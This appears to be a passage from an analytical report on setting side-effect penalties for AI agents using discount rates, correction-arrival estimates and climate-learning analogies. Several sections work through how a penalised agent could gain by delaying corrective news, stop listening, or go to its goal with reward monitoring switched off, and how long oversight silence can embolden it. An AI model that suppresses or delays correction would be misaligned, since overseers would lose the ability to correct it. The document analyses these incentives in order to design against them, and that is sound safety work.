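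Schosser (2016), in *Time (in)consistency and real options*, argues that such effects are often irrelevant. If people can borrow and lend at a risk-free rate, or reproduce the project's payoffs with traded securities, φ does not affect when they should exercise an option. Someone who wants money today can borrow it instead of giving up a valuable option early. Without a capital market, a risk-averse owner may exercise early, but only if φ is low enough. In Schosser's numerical example, the owner can take 25 now or wait for a 75% chance of 56.25, and takes the 25 only if φ is below about 0.82 (own calculation from Schosser's formula).

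Most household decisions are closer to the case without a market, since an owner can't borrow against an unbroken vase. A designer who infers the owner's patience from choices between now and later would then include φ in the penalty. Asking the owner to choose between two future dates avoids this, because φ applies to both dates and cancels out (own inference).

Discount rates can also fall further into the future for reasons unrelated to impatience. *Discounting, Diversity, and Investment* studies a class of discount functions that can describe a group whose members discount differently, or one person who is unsure which rate to use, and applies it to the standard option to invest. Suppose a designer thinks 1% and 9% are equally likely to be right. Averaging the two discount factors gives an effective rate of 4.9% over one year but 1.7% over a hundred, because the 9% case adds almost nothing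 to the average at long horizons. For the project that costs nothing to start, with m = 0.01, starting is worth 111 on average and waiting is worth 153. The agent should therefore wait, although it should start if the designer simply uses the average rate of 5% (own calculation).

### Market rate, ethical rate or training γ

Opportunity cost is the best reason for using a market rate. If an owner can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a robot that gives up 100 today to preserve something worth 103 next year makes its owner poorer. A market rate is also practical. Schosser shows that people with access to capital markets can agree on when to exercise an option even if some are more patient than others, so the designer doesn't have to ask each owner how patient they are.

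A designer should take the discount rate from markets, not from what firms say they use. According to *Sticky Discount Rates*, textbooks set a firm's discount rate equal to its cost of capital, which is the long-run real interest rate plus expected inflation. But the paper finds that firms are slow to change their nominal rates. If a firm keeps 10% while expected inflation rises from 2% to 5%, its real rate falls from about 8% to 5%. In the factory example, with prices in real terms, this drop alone would change the best choice from waiting to building (own calculation).

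The case for an ethical rate near zero is that a loss matters equally whenever it happens, especially if it falls on people who have no say in the decision. At 4% a year, the rate in Ha-Duong's climate model, harm a century from now counts for about 2% of the same harm today. At 0.1%, it counts for 90% (own calculation). Market rates reflect trades among people alive now, and many things a penalty should protect are never traded.

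But at a discount rate close to zero, the information arrival rate hardly matters, because the weight m/(m + r) approaches 1 as r approaches zero, however slowly news arrives. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* covers the limiting case, γ = 1, where only the agent's ability to pursue the true objective after the correction counts, not the reward it collects while waiting. In the project that costs nothing to start, an agent with a discount rate of 0.1% should wait for news even if it takes almost 2,000 years on average (own calculation). A designer who finds this absurd has to include another factor that shortens the horizon, such as the chance that nobody will want the option by then.

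Using the training γ keeps the penalty consistent with the rewards it has to outweigh. If a shortcut yields a reward of 0.1 per step forever, an agent with γ = 0.99 values it at 10 and one with γ = 0.999 values it at 100, so a penalty of 50 deters only the first agent. Using the training γ also lets the designer reuse value functions that the agent has already learned.

The table compares the weight of a permanent loss under each of the three choices, for a robot that takes one step per second (own calculation).

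| Average wait for news | Ethical rate, 0.1% a year | Market rate, 5% a year | Training γ of 0.996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.003 |
| A year | 0.999 | 0.95 | below 0.0001 |
| 50 years | 0.95 | 0.29 | below 0.0001 |

The choice between market and ethical rates makes no practical difference if the owner reviews the robot's work every evening, but it matters when the relevant information may take decades to arrive, as with climate policy. The training γ gives a far lower weight in every row because it discounts even an evening review to almost nothing. Training with the market rate would not solve this, since 5% a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.9999999984 per second, which is too close to 1 to train with.

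A designer can avoid the conflict by penalizing the loss once, at the moment of the act. The owner's discount rate determines the size of the penalty, and even an agent with γ = 0.97 counts an immediate penalty in full. This works when the agent's gain is also immediate, such as two seconds saved by a shortcut. If the gain is lasting, the agent undervalues it but still counts the full penalty, so the robot might leave the drain unrepaired because it gives little weight to the dry years that would follow a repair (own inference).

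## Estimating how fast the agent will learn

To derive the coefficient λ, a designer needs the chance p that the agent learns the true objective in a given step. The strongest practical objection to this approach is that p is also unknown, and a designer who has to guess p might as well guess λ directly.

Estimating p is still useful because people can count the events it describes, such as an owner correcting a robot. Errors in p also have a limited effect, because the weight on a permanent loss always lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a designer who sets p at 0.01 when it is really 0.02 uses a weight of 0.50 instead of 0.66. Setting p at 0.1 when it is really 0.2 gives a weight of 0.91 instead of 0.95. A tenfold error is more serious, since using 0.1 when the true value is 0.01 nearly doubles the weight (own calculation).

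### Counting corrections

The simplest estimate of p is the number of past corrections divided by the number of steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports such rates for Claude Code, a coding agent. New users interrupt it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Many of these interruptions reveal nothing about the objective. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% and changed the requirements in 5%. Other reasons for interrupting were that the agent was slow or that the user already had enough help. If only those 37% count, and the mix is the same for all users, the rate for experienced users falls from 9% to 3.3%. At γ = 0.99 per turn, the weight on a permanent loss then falls from 0.90 to 0.77 (own calculation). Even 3.3% may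 be too high for irreversible acts, since most corrections presumably concern work that the agent can redo. In a separate sample of agents' actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

Counting interruptions also misses some corrections. New users approve each action in advance more often than experienced users do, so they can refuse an action instead of interrupting it. The count may also fall only because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A designer who took this drop as a sign of slower learning would lower the penalty, even if the staff were watching as closely as before.

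### How long harm goes unnoticed

Another measure is the delay before people notice harm. If they take 20 steps on average, p is about 0.05. But people can review faulty work without noticing the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents' work. They tested the work and looked at the results, but their checks would not have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. So neither the number of reviews nor the reviewers' confidence is a good guide to p.

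*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which an overseer gathers cues until the cues justify stepping in. The arrival rate is then the rate of reviews multiplied by the chance that a review catches the problem. An owner who checks every evening and has a 30% chance of catching a fault each time will need 3.3 evenings on average (own calculation). If the fault doesn't show in anything the owner looks at, these checks will never reveal it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection and time, among other things, instead of just checking that people have a way to approve actions. Designers could do this by planting harmless faults and timing how long people take to find them (own inference).

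Planted faults also avoid a bias in ordinary records, which include only harm that someone has found. Suppose people discover half of all faults after a day and the other half after a year. The average delay in a one-month log would be one day, but the true average would be 183 days (own calculation).

### What a planned review is worth

If a review is already scheduled, the designer can calculate its value without estimating p. This value, called the expected value of sample information, is the average payoff of deciding after seeing the review's report, minus the average payoff of the best decision without it.

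The irreversible project is worth 200 if it is good and −200 if it is bad, and it has a 60% chance of being good. Without a report, the agent should start it, for an expected value of 40. Now suppose a reviewer will report whether the project is good and is right 80% of the time.

- A favourable report has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The project is then good with probability 0.48/0.56, or 86%, and starting it is worth 143.
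- An unfavourable report has a probability of 0.44. The project is then good with probability 0.12/0.44, or 27%, so the agent should leave it alone and gets nothing.

Deciding after the report is worth 0.56 × 143 = 80, so the report adds 40. A reviewer who was always right would add 80. One who was right 60% of the time would add nothing, because even after an unfavourable report the project would have an even chance of being good, so starting it would be no worse than leaving it alone (own calculation). Counting reviews would not capture these differences between the three reviewers.

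If the review takes place in a year and the discount rate is 5%, the report adds 40/1.05, or about 38, in present value. This is the quasi-option value of waiting for the report. It is also the right penalty for starting early if the agent's plans already include acting later (own calculation).

### Learning the rate from silence

Most corrections don't arrive on a schedule, so the designer has to estimate p while the agent is running. A gamma distribution is a common way to describe uncertainty about a rate. Its mean is its shape parameter divided by its rate parameter. The designer updates the distribution by adding 1 to the shape for each correction and 1 to the rate for each step.

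A designer who starts with a shape of 1 and a rate of 10 expects p to be 0.1, as if one correction had already come in ten steps. After 90 steps without a correction, the estimate falls to 1/(10 + 90) = 0.01. The table shows how this changes the weight at γ = 0.99 (own calculation). The third column treats the mean as the true rate. The last column averages the weight over all possible rates.

| Silent steps | Estimate of p | Weight at that estimate | Average weight |
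|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 990 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The average is lower because a rate below the mean reduces the weight by more than a rate equally far above the mean increases it.

The starting distribution strongly affects how far the estimate falls. With a shape of 10 and a rate of 100, the designer also begins with an estimate of 0.1 but is more confident in it. Ninety silent steps then lower the estimate only to 0.053 and the weight to 0.84 (own calculation). Records from other homes with similar owners would be a better basis for choosing the distribution than a guess.

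In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, one fixed policy stays best until the correction arrives only because the agent knows p. If the agent doesn't know p, each step without a correction is evidence that corrections are rare, so the penalty should fall as the wait continues. The paper's advice to set p to one divided by the average wait also fails, because with a shape of 1, rates very close to zero remain possible, which makes the average wait infinite and would require p to be zero (own calculation).

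### Silence from an owner who may not be looking

The gamma calculation takes silence as a sign that news is rare. But silence may also mean that the objective is right and the owner has nothing to correct. Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, use a rule of this second kind for climate damage. Either severe damage will never come, or it has a fixed chance h of appearing in each period. If μ is the initial probability that it will come, then after t quiet periods the probability is

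μ(1 − h)^t ÷ [μ(1 − h)^t + 1 − μ].

This falls over time, so hearing nothing is a good sign. The rule gives a similar result for a robot, as long as somebody is watching it. Suppose the robot's objective has a 50% chance of being wrong, and an attentive owner would point out a wrong objective with probability 5% per step. After 90 steps without a correction, the chance that the objective is wrong is about 1%.

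Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that nobody is looking. The same silence then lowers the chance that the objective is wrong only from 50% to 34%, and raises the chance that nobody is looking to 66%. More silence would never bring the chance that the objective is wrong below one third (own calculation).

An agent may receive few corrections because its objective is right or because nobody is checking it. Both explanations lower the penalty, but they call for different responses. If the objective is right, the agent has little left to learn and can proceed. If nobody is checking, the agent remains as uncertain as when it started, but the weight formula still gives a low penalty because no correction is coming. The agent therefore becomes bolder the longer people ignore it. In that case, the designer should get someone to check, have the agent ask, or include the expected harm in the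 task reward (own inference).

Research on monitored Markov decision processes distinguishes a missing reward from a reward of zero. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the agent receives a special symbol for "unobserved" when nobody reports its reward. If a supervisor leaves the room, the agent stops seeing rewards, but its task stays the same.

The meaning of a person's silence also depends on what they think it means. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes work in which trainers' instructions determined whether their silence meant approval or disapproval, and the agent had to interpret it accordingly to do well. *MILE* (2025) models why an expert chooses not to intervene. A simpler solution is to have owners press a button when they have looked and found nothing wrong. The designer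 could then estimate separately how often they look and how often looking leads to a correction (own inference).

Even an attentive owner's silence may be uninformative. Gerlagh and Liski point out that if 1°C of warming is safe, we can't learn what will happen above that level from seeing no damage below it. Likewise, a robot that has never taken the shortcut past the vase can't infer from its owner's silence that shortcuts are fine.

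### How slowly climate economists expect to learn

Climate economists have spent decades estimating how fast a decision maker learns, and their results are a reason not to assume that learning will be fast. *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013) reviews the early work. In Kelly and Kolstad's (1999) Bayesian model, a planner uses temperature data to learn how much heat the ocean can absorb, which takes about 90 years because random weather obscures the signal. Leach (2007) found that learning about climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a given rise in greenhouse gases, was also extremely slow.

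Kelly and Tan's model qualifies this. Their planner needs 50 to 100 years to pin down climate sensitivity to within 5%, but on average only about 17 years to rule out very high values. After about 16 years, emissions policy is typically close to what it would be under full knowledge, because the remaining uncertainty hardly affects the decision. At a discount rate of 5%, an average wait of 17 years gives a weight of 0.54 and one of 90 years gives 0.18 (own calculation). A designer should therefore estimate how long the agent will take to settle the question that could change its decision. For a robot, that could be whether the vase is worth a two-second detour, which it can learn without knowing the vase's exact value.

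Learning can also be slowest where the stakes are highest. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Urban, Holden and colleagues (2014), in *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity*, calculated that observations would distinguish a sensitivity of 1.5°C from 3°C by 2030 and 3°C from 4.5°C by 2040, but 4.5°C from 6°C only by 2065. Higher sensitivities are harder to tell apart because the ocean then takes longer to respond.

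If the same is true of an agent's side effects, multiplying an average loss by an average weight gives the wrong penalty. Suppose a loss is equally likely to be 2, with news arriving after 16 years, or 18, with news arriving after 51 years. At a discount rate of 5%, multiplying the averages gives a penalty of 2.6, but the correct penalty is 1.2 (own calculation). With the higher penalty, the agent would wait too long for news that comes late. The designer might also leave the larger harm out of the task reward, expecting someone to point it out soon.

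### When the agent can change the rate

A decision can speed up or slow down learning. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues find in *Solar Geoengineering Learning and Experimentation* that deploying technology to cool the planet directly would slow learning under current conditions. An AI agent whose penalty grows with p can likewise gain by making correction less likely, which was one argument for a constant λ.

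The project with a 60% chance of being good shows why. Suppose a penalised agent's score for starting the project is the income it expects before the news arrives, minus the penalty, and its score for waiting is zero. If the news takes ten years on average, the score for starting is 13 − 53 = −40, so the agent waits. If the agent can make the news take a hundred years, the score becomes 33 − 13 = 20, so the agent gains 20 by delaying the news and then starting. But the true expected value falls from 80 for waiting to 40 for starting (own calculation).

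The agent's score for starting equals the value of starting minus the value of waiting. Delaying the news lowers the value of waiting from 80 to 20, but the agent doesn't count this as a loss. An agent that maximises expected true reward would, because it can get 80 if the news comes on time and at most 40 if it doesn't. It would give up as much as 40 to prevent the delay (own calculation).

The agent has an incentive to interfere only if the penalty follows the actual p and the agent can influence p, foresee the effect on its penalty, and escape any other penalty for interfering. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* rules the problem out by assuming that the correction time is independent of everything the agent does. A designer could get a similar result by fixing p in advance, or by using the value p would have had if the agent had done nothing (own inference).

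The case for the agent that values information holds only if the agent expects the news to be true, will act on it, and has a reason to want it. At 90% confidence, with news ten years away on average, the agent would start the project at once, and later news would be worthless because it couldn't undo the project. The agent would then have no reason to keep the news coming, and a small loss of reward could be enough to make it stop listening (own inference). *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which an agent can press a button to monitor its rewards but loses reward while the monitoring is on. The best policy there is to go straight to the goal with the monitoring off.

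London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the conditions under which free information never lowers expected utility. The agent must be consistent over time and have well-behaved prior beliefs, and its acts must not change the probabilities of the states it is learning about. The guarantee can also fail when others react to what someone has learned. An agent that expects its owner to misread a report and cancel a good project may therefore prefer that nobody writes the report (own inference).

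### Assistants that calculate the value of asking

An agent that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for a correction, and it can estimate how much an answer would help. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for doing this in assistants based on language models. When a request is ambiguous, the assistant lists possible interpretations and gives each a weight. It then simulates how the user would answer several candidate questions and how much each answer would improve its response. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the effort the user would spend reading and writing.

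In simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that asks whichever question most reduces its uncertainty. With a small language model and the largest word budget, that version asked 9.1 questions per conversation and scored 0.54 for correctness, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.55. Fast learning is therefore not always useful, which gives designers another reason to measure whether new information would change a decision.

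REVOIR also asks fewer questions when users can correct an answer afterwards, 2.6 instead of 5.6 under the same budget. It sets the chance of a correction at one minus the weight of the most likely interpretation, rather than measuring it. If that weight is 70%, the assumed chance is 30%, whether or not the user reads the answer. If the user reads only half the answers, the true chance is at most half the chance that an answer is wrong (own inference).

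Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method with an inattentive simulated user, who brushed off 20% of requests for clarification with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still performed well, and held up at much higher rates. But this user always replied, so the assistant could tell it had learned nothing. A user who silently accepts a wrong answer would be a harder test. The researchers also had people judge 89 of the simulated users' decisions to accept or reject an answer. The people agreed with 64 of 71 acceptances but only 8 of 18 rejections, so simulated users may be a poor guide to how often real users object.

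The method has other limits for irreversible acts. It looks only one exchange ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users. Counting on a later correction makes sense only if the correction can still help, as it can after a poor answer to a question but not after a broken vase. Before an irreversible act, the assistant should therefore set the value of later corrections to zero and rely on asking (own inference).

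### When the owner doesn't know the answer yet

Asking the owner works if they know what they want, but an owner who has never thought about whether to remove the hedge may need to work it out first. London and Mohseni examine when such reflection is worthwhile. In their model, a person splits an option into more specific versions and discovers that some are better than others.

Suppose clearing a shelf seems worth 10, but the owner suspects there are two ways to do it, one worth 12 and the other 8, and doesn't yet know which is which. Choosing without reflection is worth 10 on average, and choosing after reflection is worth 12, so reflection adds 2 (own calculation). London and Mohseni prove that reflecting on the best available option always has positive expected value if reflection uses up nothing of value, the ways of carrying out that option might differ in value, and the person's current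 valuation equals their expected valuation after reflection.

If each round of reflection causes some loss and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the person should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the loss. With gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and a loss of 0.4 per round, the person should reflect three times, for a net gain of 2.3 (own calculation).

These results can't give us an arrival rate. They show that reflection has value, but how much depends on how likely the owner thinks it is that unfamiliar distinctions will matter, and the theory takes that judgement as given. It also doesn't cover when people will reflect. The condition on current valuations is demanding, because an owner who expects to discover harm on reflection must already have lowered their valuation of the plan by the expected harm. Someone who has forgotten about the vase hasn't done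 that, and a record of past corrections won't show when they will remember it.
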